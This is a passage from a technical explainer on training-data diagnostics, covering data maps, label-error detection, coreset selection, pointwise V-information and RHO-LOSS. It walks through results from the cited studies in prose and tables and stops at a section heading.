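3. They trained a linear classifier to separate flipped from untouched examples, with confidence as its only input. On a balanced test sample it made no mistakes. A classifier with variability as its only input did much worse, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 70%.
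4. They applied the confidence classifier to the original maps, without planted errors. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI.

Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. (The paper gives the sample as 50 from each group, which can't be right for WinoGrande if only 31 were flagged.)

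The classifier's flags are therefore usually justified, but it seems to miss most of the doubtful examples. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are doubtful, it missed over 5,000 and caught about 20. The same arithmetic for SNLI gives about 21,000 missed and 11,000 caught. These numbers are rough, because 4% of 50 is only two examples and "too ambiguous" isn't the same as "wrong". They still help explain why removing the noise from WinoGrande and retraining made little difference to performance, a result Swayamdipta and colleagues report only in a footnote. The researchers attribute it to the small amount of noise, and deleting 31 of 40,000 examples could hardly have changed much.

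The planted errors were also about as easy to find as errors can be, because each was an example whose answer the model had predicted with near certainty, with its label switched to the only other possible answer. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, compared 18 methods of finding wrong labels on nine datasets, some with errors planted at random and some with real ones. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the errors come first and roughly equal to the share of errors in the dataset if the order is random.

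| Dataset | Errors | Share of labels wrong | Average precision of data-map confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel enquiries) | planted | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | planted | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| SST (film reviews) | planted | 4.9% | 0.49 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | real | 2.0% | 0.25 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news text) | real | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Slot Inconsistencies, companies | real | 23.8% | 0.66 |

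Confidence is still much better than chance at detecting the real errors, about twelve times better on IMDb. But it falls well short of the perfect score from the label-flip test. The other methods also fell well short, and confidence was competitive with most of them.

Real errors are harder to detect because people tend to repeat the same mistake, as with the birds labelled "dog" that the area under the margin misses. In CoNLL-2003, the annotators sometimes marked a sports team as a place and sometimes as an organisation. Klie and colleagues examined 293 errors in that dataset and classed 165 as hard to detect because fewer than a quarter of the methods caught them. About three quarters of these 165 were inconsistencies of this kind. Low confidence and a low margin pick out much the same examples. *DynClean* (2025), a method for cleaning automatically labelled names, plots the low-margin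 examples of CoNLL-2003 on a data map, where most fall in the hard-to-learn region.

It is harder to tell errors from legitimate disagreement. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 inference pairs and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Ranking the labels by data-map confidence to find these errors gave an average precision of 22.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random order. GPT-4, which could read the written reasons, reached 31.3%, and the other annotators' judgements reached 46.5%.

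These numbers may understate how well data maps work, because the model behind the map was small and trained on only those 500 pairs. Counting how many of the four annotators chose a label scored 40.8% alone but left many ties. Breaking those ties by data-map confidence raised the score to 50.4%, the best of any method Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried. Confidence seems to add information that the annotator count lacks.

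Examples may also be hard to learn simply because they are rare. Poesina and colleagues built their Romanian training set of 58,114 sentence pairs automatically, using linking phrases such as "in contrast" to assign labels. Two of the four classes, contrastive and entailment, had only 2,592 and 1,300 pairs. All of these pairs were in the hard-to-learn third, so deleting that third would have removed both classes. Poesina and colleagues take the model's low confidence as a sign of wrong labels, and some of the labels probably are wrong, because automatic and human labels agreed only moderately well on the test data. But when they trained the model on extra copies of the rare pairs, its F1 score for the contrastive class rose from 0.01 to 0.31 on test data labelled by people, so the labels must have carried some usable information.

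Training on only the hard-to-learn third of the Romanian data was worse: the model reached 31% accuracy and assigned almost every pair to one class. The ambiguous third gave 73% accuracy, as good as the full dataset, but its average F1 score over the four classes was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the full dataset, because it did badly on the rare classes. On WinoGrande, by contrast, the hard-to-learn third was nearly as good as the ambiguous third. WinoGrande's labels were carefully checked, which may be why its hard-to-learn region has so few examples.

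### Where people disagree

"Ambiguous" on a data map describes the model's behaviour, and people might find the same example clear. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with people's on the SNLI development set, where each of about 9,800 pairs has labels from several annotators. They measured agreement on a pair by checking whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the others and averaging the results. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the training and development sets together so that the development pairs would appear on the map.

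Agreement among annotators closely followed confidence, and variability added little information once confidence was known. People agreed on most high-confidence pairs and often disagreed on low-confidence ones, so the disputed pairs lie mostly towards the bottom of the map. The "ambiguous" label on the right-hand side is therefore a little misleading. The set leaves out pairs on which the annotators reached no majority, so the most disputed cases are missing.

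Swayamdipta and colleagues concluded that confidence reflects uncertainty in the example itself and variability reflects uncertainty in the model. They compared both measures with estimates from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. Repeating a prediction with different parts switched off gives an average and a spread, and researchers use the spread to measure what the model doesn't know. On WinoGrande, both measures correlated loosely with the dropout estimates, at about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability.

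The link to human agreement also depends on where the labels come from. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to relabel images from MNIST and from an artificial set of deliberately unclear digits. A generative network had made the unclear digits by blending two digits, and another model had labelled them. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Their majority answer differed from the existing label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the artificial ones.

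Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small networks on the artificial digits with three kinds of label, and drew data maps from the last five of 40 epochs. For a network with two hidden layers, they report these correlations between confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure about an image:

| Labels used in training | Correlation of confidence with human uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Soft labels (the annotators' answers as a spread of probabilities) | −0.72 |
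| The annotators' majority answer | −0.38 |
| The original machine-made labels | −0.10 |

The figure for soft labels is strong partly because a network that learns to reproduce a split vote must give the winning digit a lower probability. The majority-answer row is a fairer counterpart of the SNLI experiment, and it shows the same link, but weaker. With machine-made labels the link almost disappears. Those networks had an average confidence of 0.82 even on the images that divided the annotators, and none of these images fell in the hard-to-learn region. Evidently, labels that most people would reject can still be easy to learn if they follow a regular rule. The experiment covers only digits and small networks, but the same could easily happen with other machine-labelled data.

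### Mapping text that a language model wrote

Data maps have a new use in diagnosing training data written by language models, which is now common. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used six openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families to write artificial versions of existing human-written datasets. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, tagging emotions in Twitter posts, tagging parts of speech and working out the grammatical structure of sentences. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the artificial and human versions and compared the maps.

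The maps showed gaps that would be hard to find by reading samples. Gemma 27B, the largest of the models, produced sentiment and part-of-speech data with all three regions in roughly the same proportions as human data. Its emotion data had no hard-to-learn region. Its sentence-structure data had no easy-to-learn region, which suggests that the annotations weren't consistent enough for RoBERTa to learn even simple cases. More than a quarter of the generated structures needed repairs to form valid trees, but the map looked nearly the same when Lago and colleagues plotted only the unrepaired ones. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when they requested ambiguous examples.

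Datasets with similar maps aren't necessarily interchangeable. The sentiment map for Llama's reviews was among the closest to the human one, but on the human test set RoBERTa-large reached 40.7% accuracy after training on Llama's reviews and 58.1% after training on the human ones. A data map comes from a model trained on the same dataset, so it can show how consistently the examples fit together but not whether they fit the task. To check that, Lago and colleagues still needed test data that people had written and labelled.

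## How far can a data map be trusted on another run, model or dataset?

A data map records how one model, started from one random seed, behaved on one dataset. But its labels, such as "hard-to-learn" and "ambiguous", sound like descriptions of the examples themselves. If they are, a second run or a different model should sort the examples in much the same way, and one map could serve many projects. If the labels describe the model instead, each new map requires training a model on the full dataset.

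Swayamdipta and colleagues tested only briefly whether a data map holds up across runs and models. They trained RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande with five random seeds and found an average correlation between runs of 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability, which they call fairly stable. At a correlation of 0.75, one run's values account for only about 56% of the variation in another's. Maps drawn with weaker models had the same three regions, less sharply separated, but a given example could fall in a different region.

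### Another run of the same model

Kwok, Anand and colleagues tested the effect of the seed more thoroughly in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024). They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 forty times. In every run they computed eight scores, including average loss, forgetting events, GraNd, EL2N and a version of the area under the margin.

If two researchers each average a score over five runs of their own and rank the 50,000 images by it, the median image's rank differs between them by 3% to 10% of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places), depending on the score. If both keep the harder half, they disagree about 5% to 20% of the images, compared with about 50% for two random halves. Hard images had the noisiest scores. Easy images had steadier scores, but these were so close together that the ranks still moved. These figures are for five-run averages,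 whereas a data map normally comes from a single run.

Some scores vary less between runs than others. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared 13 scoring methods, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rankings from different runs agreed best for methods that follow the model's outputs through training, such as data maps, the area under the margin and average loss, and for one that measures how far an example lies from typical ones. GraNd was among the less consistent. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.95 between one run's scores, computed after 30 epochs, and the average over five runs. This slightly overstates the agreement if, as it seems, the average includes that run.

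### Another score, another model

Different scores largely agree once the noise is averaged out. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over all 40 runs, added two scores from earlier work, and looked for directions along which the scores vary together. A single direction accounted for about 85% of the variation, and all the scores contributed to it almost equally. Forgetting counts, margins and error norms therefore mostly measure one thing, which we can call difficulty, and a score that takes little compute can often replace one that takes much more. However, rankings by the shared direction were about as unstable as rankings by a typical single score, so combining scores doesn't remove the noise.

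This is decent evidence that the "hard" label reflects something about the example. It is much weaker evidence about "ambiguous", because the scores did not include variability, and Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear whether variability adds a second dimension.

Difficulty scores still depend on the model. Kwok and colleagues also trained networks of different widths and depths, including some from VGG, an older family of image networks. Many images had a different average difficulty in different networks, by more than the seeds could explain. For most of the scoring methods, a simple classifier could tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error using only the scores of the eight images most sensitive to the choice of network. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than guessing. Seedat and colleagues, by contrast, found similar scores across two image networks. Both results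 can be true, since a ranking of 50,000 images can stay much the same overall while particular images move a long way.

For text, the best evidence comes from Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*. They drew data maps of MultiNLI with several language models and compared the most ambiguous third of examples on each map. Maps from two sizes of DeBERTaV3 shared only slightly fewer ambiguous examples than maps from two seeds of one size. By chance, two maps would share a third of their ambiguous examples.

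Du and colleagues then trained DeBERTaV3-Large on the ambiguous third and tested it on AdversarialNLI, three rounds of questions that people wrote to defeat earlier models. With its own map, the model scored within a point of the same model trained on everything, so the out-of-distribution gain from the 2020 experiments did not appear. With a map from BERT-Large, an older and weaker model, it beat full training by 2.1, 3.5 and 2.7 points in the three rounds, though it lost 1.8 points on MultiNLI. The training settings favour full training, because they were tuned for it and reused for the subsets. A map made with one model can therefore help train another, and the learner's own map isn't necessarily the best one. The scoring model still has to be reasonably strong. With a map from the tiny ELECTRA-Small, the first-round score fell from 59.9% to 50.7%.

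### Repeating the selection experiment

In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) repeated the selection test on SNLI with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. They trained for six epochs on the whole dataset to draw the map, then trained one new model on each subset. The accuracies below are on the SNLI test set.

| Training data | Test accuracy (%) |
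|---|---|
| All of it | 89.8 |
| Random third | 87.9 |
| Ambiguous third | 88.9 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 82.9 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 58.6 |
| Half easy, half ambiguous | 88.1 |
| Half easy, half hard | 60.0 |
| Half hard, half ambiguous | 40.2 |
| Equal parts of all three | 51.5 |

Every subset is a third of the dataset. The ambiguous third again beat the random third, this time by about a point. RoBERTa-large had done slightly better with its hard-to-learn third than with a random one, but DistilRoBERTa reached only 58.6% with the hard-to-learn third, on a task with three possible answers.

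The mixtures suggest that wrong labels may be the cause. When the hard examples make up only half of the subset, they are the hardest sixth of the dataset instead of the hardest third, and wrong labels should be most concentrated there. Bishnu and Gondoputro found several there. In one pair, two beige dogs are playing in the snow, the second sentence says that two dogs are outside, and the label is "contradiction". If many labels in that half of the subset are wrong, the model is trained on conflicting labels, which would explain why even the mixture with easy examples failed. That doesn't explain why RoBERTa-large did so well when trained on its own hardest third. The model was larger, Swayamdipta and colleagues retuned the learning rate for every subset, and they reported the best of three runs. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody seems to have tested them separately.

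### Hard examples in active learning

Active learning has the same trouble with hard examples. A researcher who can afford to label only a few examples from a large pool uses an algorithm to pick them, often choosing those the current model is least sure about. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that such methods barely improved on random choice in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Data maps showed that this was because the algorithms tended to pick examples with low confidence and low variability, which the model couldn't learn.

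Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found the same for sentence pairs. Their pool of 60,000 pairs came in equal parts from SNLI, WANLI (pairs written partly by a language model) and AdversarialNLI. Each algorithm started with 500 labelled pairs and added 500 at a time up to 4,000, and none consistently beat random choice.

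To find out which examples caused the problem, they used RoBERTa-large to draw a data map of the whole pool and sorted the pairs by confidence into easy, medium, hard and "impossible" (confidence of 0.25 or less). Then they trained new models on 4,000 pairs in various mixtures. Test accuracies are in percent, and guessing gives about 33.

| Training mixture | SNLI | MultiNLI (not in the pool) | WANLI | AdversarialNLI |
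|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 86.0 | 76.2 | 68.3 | 36.9 |
| Easy, medium and hard | 85.0 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 37.8 |
| Medium and hard | 76.3 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 39.1 |
| All four | 79.1 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 38.4 |
| Hard and impossible | 33.6 | 32.7 | 45.9 | 34.0 |

Training on hard and impossible pairs alone taught the model almost nothing. On AdversarialNLI, the most difficult test, the order partly reversed, and training on medium and hard pairs worked best. The gain was only 2.3 points on a test where every model was close to guessing, but differences between the data sources could explain it. The impossible pairs from SNLI and WANLI often had wrong labels or no clear answer, while those from AdversarialNLI more often needed real reasoning, such as working out someone's age from a date of birth. Whether an example at a given position on a data map is good for training can therefore depend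 on its source.

When Snijders and colleagues removed the worst quarter of each source and repeated the experiment, the algorithms that look for uncertainty recovered. The best of them reached 77.8% on MultiNLI, against 74.2% for random choice, whereas with the full pool it had reached 75.6%, against 74.4%. But drawing the map requires a label for every pair in the pool, which active learning is meant to avoid, so the experiment is more a diagnosis than a practical method.

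### Why the hardest examples fail at small budgets

When few examples are kept, choosing the hardest ones can give lower accuracy than choosing at random, even in clean datasets. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, removed 90% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 34.0% when they kept the most forgotten images, 28.1% when they kept those with the lowest area under the margin, and 79.0% when they kept a random tenth.

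Their explanation is lost coverage, as Paul and colleagues had guessed. To measure it, they compared images using the internal activations of a network trained on the full dataset. They then averaged the distance from each test image to the nearest image in the kept subset. With 30% of the data removed, the average was practically the same for the most forgotten images (0.492) and random ones (0.496). With 90% removed, it was 0.631 for the most forgotten images and 0.589 for random ones, so the hard subset covered the test images less closely. Easy images tend to be in crowded parts of the space, where each one can represent many others. A large subset of hard images still contains plenty of easy ones, but a small subset may contain none. The difference in distance looks modest next to a 45-point gap in accuracy, so coverage as measured here may not be the whole explanation.

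Wrong labels also do more damage as the subset shrinks. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and a score ranks all of those examples as hardest. If we keep the hardest half, 20% of the subset is mislabelled. If we keep the hardest fifth, 50% is mislabelled, and if we keep the hardest tenth, every label is wrong. Real scores don't rank errors so neatly, but the mislabelled share still grows as we keep fewer of the hardest examples.

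Label noise can't be the main cause in CIFAR-10, because fewer than 0.5% of its labels are wrong, according to an estimate cited by Seedat and colleagues. That is at most 250 images, or 5% of the 5,000 left after removing 90% of the training set. Wrong labels probably matter much more in SNLI and other crowd-labelled data.

Seedat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hard example: mislabelled ones, outliers that don't belong in the dataset (a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits), and atypical ones, which are rare but valid, such as an object seen unusually close up. A researcher would want to remove the first two and keep the third, or even collect more of it. They planted examples of each kind and tested whether the 13 methods could find them. Data maps and the area under the margin worked best overall. Randomly switched labels were much easier to find than atypical images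 or the plausible mistakes people make, like labelling a car as a truck, and detection got worse as the share of planted examples grew. Researchers also can't tell from the scores which kind of hard example a dataset contains.

### Mixing, coverage and random choice

The simplest fix is to put some easy examples back, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did with the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande. When the selected subset is large, there is little lost performance to recover. In the SNLI repetition above, a mix of half easy and half ambiguous examples did slightly worse than the ambiguous third alone.

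Coverage-centric selection (CCS), the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, makes the mixing systematic. Suppose we want to keep 100 of 1,000 examples.

1. Discard the very hardest, say 50, as probable errors.
2. Divide the range of scores among the rest into bands of equal width. Most examples are easy, so the bands might hold 10, 40, 100, 200 and 600 examples, from hardest to easiest.
3. Share the 100 places equally among the bands, and pass on any places that a small band can't fill. The hardest band gives all of its 10 examples, and the others give 22, 22, 23 and 23, drawn at random.

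Random choice would take about 60 of its 100 examples from the easiest band. Hardest-first selection would take none from that band and would keep the 50 examples that CCS discarded, plus the two hardest bands. With 90% of the data removed, CCS beat random choice by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 points on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 show that this advantage isn't universal. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning* uses a related fix, drawing examples at random with probabilities that depend on their scores and on how much of the dataset is removed.

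Random selection is a strong baseline. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, explains that large datasets contain so many near-duplicates that a random subset usually covers most of the variety. According to the survey, random selection starts to fall behind other methods when about 90% of the data is removed.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods on four image datasets, training a ResNet-18 from scratch on every subset. Training on the 5% of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N gave 14.98% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.52%. Their version of EL2N scores images after one epoch, which is earlier than the original paper recommends, but scoring at epoch 20 still left it 26 to 30 points behind random choice at small subset sizes. EL2N also did poorly on a four-class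 set of retinal scans, reaching 27.65% with 5% of the data, while random choice came within a point of training on the full dataset.

Forgetting counts often ranked first when half of the data or more was kept, but the methods were close together at those sizes. At small sizes the best method was usually herding, which ignores difficulty and picks images one by one so that their average stays close to the class average. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet it beat random choice by 3.9 points. Older comparisons may have underrated it, because Liu and Han found a sign error in a widely used code library that made herding pick the farthest image instead of the nearest. Fixing the error raised herding's accuracy on a tenth of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%.

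Across 54 combinations of method, dataset and subset size, the selected data did worse than random data of the same size in 34, and beat it by more than one point in only 9. Replacing ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer changed the middle of the ranking of methods, but EL2N stayed last at small subset sizes, so its failure there, at least, doesn't depend much on the model.

### Difficulty without a training history

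Data maps need a record of the whole training run, but *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) measures difficulty with two finished models. V is a family of models, such as all versions of BERT, and V-usable information is the amount of information about the label that this family can extract from the input. For example, encrypting a review destroys none of its information in the classical sense, but BERT could no longer use any of it.

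To score single examples, they fine-tune one copy of the model normally. They fine-tune a second copy on the same labels with every input left blank, so it can learn only how common each label is. The score is the pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI = log₂(probability of the label with the input) − log₂(probability of the label without it)

The average PVI over a held-out set is the dataset's V-usable information. If the three invented reviews were held-out examples from a dataset where half of the reviews are positive, the blank-input model would give every label a probability of 0.5. With the probabilities from epoch 5, A would have a PVI of 0.96 bits, B 0.26 and C −1.32. A negative PVI means that the model gave the label a lower probability than the blank-input model did, which can happen when the label is wrong. Several of the lowest-PVI sentences in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled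 as grammatical or not, were mislabelled.

PVI ignores the training history, so it depends on when training stops. Stopping after epoch 4 would give B 0.68 bits instead of 0.26. Overtraining distorts scores across the whole dataset. In the SNLI experiments, V-usable information was lowest after ten epochs, although test accuracy had barely dropped. The formula is also meant for held-out examples, so scoring an entire training set would mean holding out each part in turn and retraining.

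PVI is measured in bits, so it can be compared across datasets, unlike positions on data maps. It can also be used to test which features of the input a model relies on. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words of SNLI pairs labelled "entailment", the average PVI fell only from 1.19 to 1.13 bits, so BERT hardly needed the word order. PVI and data maps broadly agree about which examples are difficult, since average PVI differs clearly between the regions of a map.

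PVI also partly answers whether difficulty belongs to the example or the model. For BERT-base on SNLI, scores from different seeds had a correlation above 0.85. Between four different language models, the correlation was above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this difference to CoLA having less information that these models can use, which makes more of each score noise. In a dataset with no usable information, the scores of two models should hardly correlate. Even a stable score holds only for its own dataset. The review "That was great!" could appear in a collection of film reviews or of restaurant reviews, and its PVI would probably differ between the two, even with the same model.

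## Why compare a model's loss with a reference model's?

The learner's own losses often can't show whether an example is unlearnt or mislabelled, but a second model can help. Pointwise V-information already uses one, to measure how much the input helps. The learnability score uses a model that has learnt something about the task, to estimate how much the learner could still gain:

learnability score = learner's current loss − reference model's loss

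Here are three more invented reviews:

| Review | Learner's loss | Reference model's loss | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| F | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The learner gives E's label a probability of 0.14, and the reference model gives it 0.74. Both models give F's label about 0.02 and G's label more than 0.95.

A program that ranks by the learner's loss picks F. But a reference model trained on other reviews also gives F's label a very low probability, so the label is probably wrong, and an update on F would push the learner towards an answer that similar reviews contradict. Ranking by the difference between the two models' losses puts E first. The reference model gets E right, so the learner can probably learn to as well. G scores near zero because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from it.

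The reference loss alone would be a poor guide, because a program that picks the example with the lowest reference loss would pick G. A low score also doesn't prove that F's label is wrong, because the reference model may never have been trained on that kind of review. "Learnable" only means that the reference model could learn the example from its own training data.

### From held-out loss to a difference of two losses

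Mindermann and colleagues call selection by this score reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. They arrived at the score by asking which candidate would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the learner trained on it next. The direct way to answer this would be to update a copy of the learner on each candidate and measure each copy's held-out loss. With 320 candidates, that takes 320 trial updates and 320 passes over the held-out set to choose the data for one real update.

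Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, makes the trial updates unnecessary. Suppose a candidate has input x and label y, and write "seen" for all the data the learner has trained on so far. The rule gives:

p(held-out labels | seen, candidate) = p(held-out labels | seen) × p(y | x, seen, held-out) / p(y | x, seen)

The best candidate is the one that makes the left side largest, because the held-out loss is minus its logarithm. On the right, the first factor is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. (This assumes that an input without its label teaches the model nothing.) Taking logarithms of the rest leaves:

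score = loss on y after training on seen data − loss on y after training on seen and held-out data

The formula relies on the fact that the candidate's label helps to predict the held-out labels exactly as much as the held-out labels help to predict the candidate's. The second is much easier to measure, because one model trained with the held-out data can score every candidate. If everything were exact, E's score of 1.7 would mean that learning E reduces the loss, summed over the whole held-out set, by 1.7.

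Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the second model would need retraining after every step. Mindermann and colleagues therefore made three approximations:

1. They train both models by ordinary gradient updates instead of exact Bayesian inference.
2. They train the reference model on the held-out data only and never update it. Its loss on each training example then needs computing only once. This fixed number is the irreducible loss.
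3. They use a reference model that is smaller than the learner.

To see how much these approximations change the ranking, they built a near-exact version of the rule from ensembles of five networks, which they trained to convergence after every batch. They switched 10% of the labels in QMNIST, a version of MNIST with 50,000 extra images, then added the approximations one after another and compared the rankings during the first epoch.

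| Approximation added | Rank correlation with the near-exact rule |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch instead of training to convergence | 0.76 |
| No updates to the reference model | 0.63 |
| A reference model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.51 is fairly loose agreement. Part of the disagreement arises because each version trains on the examples it picks, so the models become increasingly different. Still, the derivation supports using the score more strongly than it supports the exact ranking that the practical method produces.

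The derivation also covers only a single candidate, whereas real training picks a batch. Picking the highest-scoring candidates is nearly optimal only if learning one hardly changes the scores of the others, which fails if the top candidates are near-copies of each other. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) derives a similar difference between two models' losses for choosing a fixed subset of text. It has the same limitation because it scores each point separately, so nothing encourages variety.

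### The procedure

In the main experiments of Mindermann and colleagues, RHO-LOSS works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on held-out data, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
2. Run it once over the training set and store its loss on every example.
3. Draw 320 training examples at random.
4. Run the learner on all 320 to get its current losses, and subtract the stored ones.
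5. Update the learner on the 32 examples with the highest differences.
6. Return to step 3 until training ends.

If review E came up in step 3, the learner would probably train on it. On the next pass through the data, its loss might be 0.5, for a score of 0.2, and the learner would choose other examples instead.

### Results on seven datasets

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on seven datasets: QMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger set of small photographs), CoLA, SST-2 (sentences labelled by sentiment) and Clothing-1M. Clothing-1M has over a million web images of clothes in 14 classes, with labels also taken from the web. The table compares RHO-LOSS with training in random order. Epochs here measure the number of updates, so halving the epochs halves the learner's updates.

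| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs to target, random order | Epochs to target, RHO-LOSS | Final accuracy, random order | Final accuracy, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 79 | 39 | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels switched | 75% | 62 | 27 | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% | 61% |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 80% | 83% |
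| SST-2 | 90% | 6 | 3 | 90% | 92% |
| CoLA | 75% | 34 | 3 | 76% | 80% |

The Clothing-1M result is the most impressive and the closest to the intended use, which is training on large web datasets with many errors. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Averaged over five network designs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer updates than random order. The reference model was a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on a tenth of the training data. It reached only 62% accuracy, and all 40 runs used the same copy.

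The saving in computation was much smaller. RHO-LOSS used 2.7 times fewer floating-point operations to match the best accuracy reached with random order, including those used to train the reference model. Most of the gap between 2.7 and 18 comes from scoring, because the learner has to run on ten candidates for every one it trains on.

The score seems to need both the learner's loss and the reference loss. On Clothing-1M, selecting by the learner's loss alone ended at 65% accuracy, and selecting by low reference loss alone ended at 48%. Neither ever reached the 69% target.

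For the smaller datasets, CIFAR and the sentence datasets, Mindermann and colleagues trained every learner on half of the training set and the reference model on the other half. This gave RHO-LOSS some information from data that the baseline never used. To remove this advantage, they ran another experiment in which they split the whole training set in two, trained a small reference model on each half and used it to score the other half. Both methods could then train on all the data. Random order took 142 epochs to reach 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and RHO-LOSS took 87, so RHO-LOSS kept most of its speedup. But its lead in final accuracy shrank from 7 points to 0.3 on CIFAR-100 (68.1% against 67.8%) and from 4 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

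The baselines were also fairly weak. These runs used default hyperparameters, and random order reached 67.8% on CIFAR-100, whereas Xu and colleagues got 79.24% from a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset. A speedup over an untuned run may not carry over to a well-tuned one. Mindermann and colleagues also varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and RHO-LOSS beat random order at nearly all settings. The exceptions were settings where random order did very badly.

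Later tests by other researchers are mixed:

- Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, used 100 classes of WebVision, a collection of mislabelled and ambiguous web images. RHO-LOSS ended at 42% accuracy and random order at 27%.
- *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reports that RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy on image classification within a few epochs, then stopped improving and ended below other selection methods.
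- Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, fine-tuned two language models on four tasks and kept half of each batch. With Llama-3.1-8B, RHO-LOSS averaged 53.7% over the tasks, a random half 52.6% and the whole batch 54.2%. The order was the same with Qwen2.5-7B.

Mindermann and colleagues compared batches of equal size, testing whether 32 selected examples beat 32 random ones. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter baseline, comparing 64 selected examples with all 128 candidates. RHO-LOSS still beat random selection, but it did worse than training on all the candidates.

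### Wrong labels and rare classes

Selection by loss fails when labels are wrong, and RHO-LOSS is meant to prevent this. When Mindermann and colleagues switched 10% of the labels at random, selection by loss or by gradient length picked far more wrong labels than random choice did. RHO-LOSS picked fewer, even with a small reference model. A random error can't be predicted from other data, so even a weak reference model gives it a high loss.

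They also tested systematic errors. On QMNIST they took the four classes that a trained model confused most often and switched half of the labels in each, so that, for example, half of the 2s were labelled as 5s. In another test they trained on artificial digits with more than one plausible label. Selection by loss got worse in both tests, while RHO-LOSS continued to perform well. RHO-LOSS seems to handle systematic errors better than the area under the margin did, but the cases may differ. The researchers describe corrupting the training points, and if the held-out labels stayed clean, the reference model learnt from better labels than the learner did. In an ordinary dataset, the held-out part would contain the same systematic errors, and the reference model would learn them.

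For the low-relevance experiment, Mindermann and colleagues kept every image from 20 random CIFAR-100 classes but only 6% of the images from the other 80, so the 20 common classes made up 80% of the data. An image from a common class was about 17 times as likely to appear in the test set as one from a rare class. Selection by loss and by gradient length favoured the rare classes because the learner does badly on them. RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer rare images than random selection did, because the reference model had also seen few of them and had a high loss on them.

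Selecting examples by the difference between the model's loss and a reference model's, as RHO-LOSS does, helps average accuracy but may hurt rare classes. *REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) reports that selecting by plain loss gives more consistent results on the worst class of an imbalanced dataset, though RHO-LOSS is better on average. REDUCR keeps the difference of losses but trains one reference model per class, with extra weight on that class, and gives higher priority to classes on which the learner's held-out loss is high. On Clothing-1M, it improved test accuracy on the worst class by around 15% over the best earlier online methods.

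### When the learner overtakes the reference model

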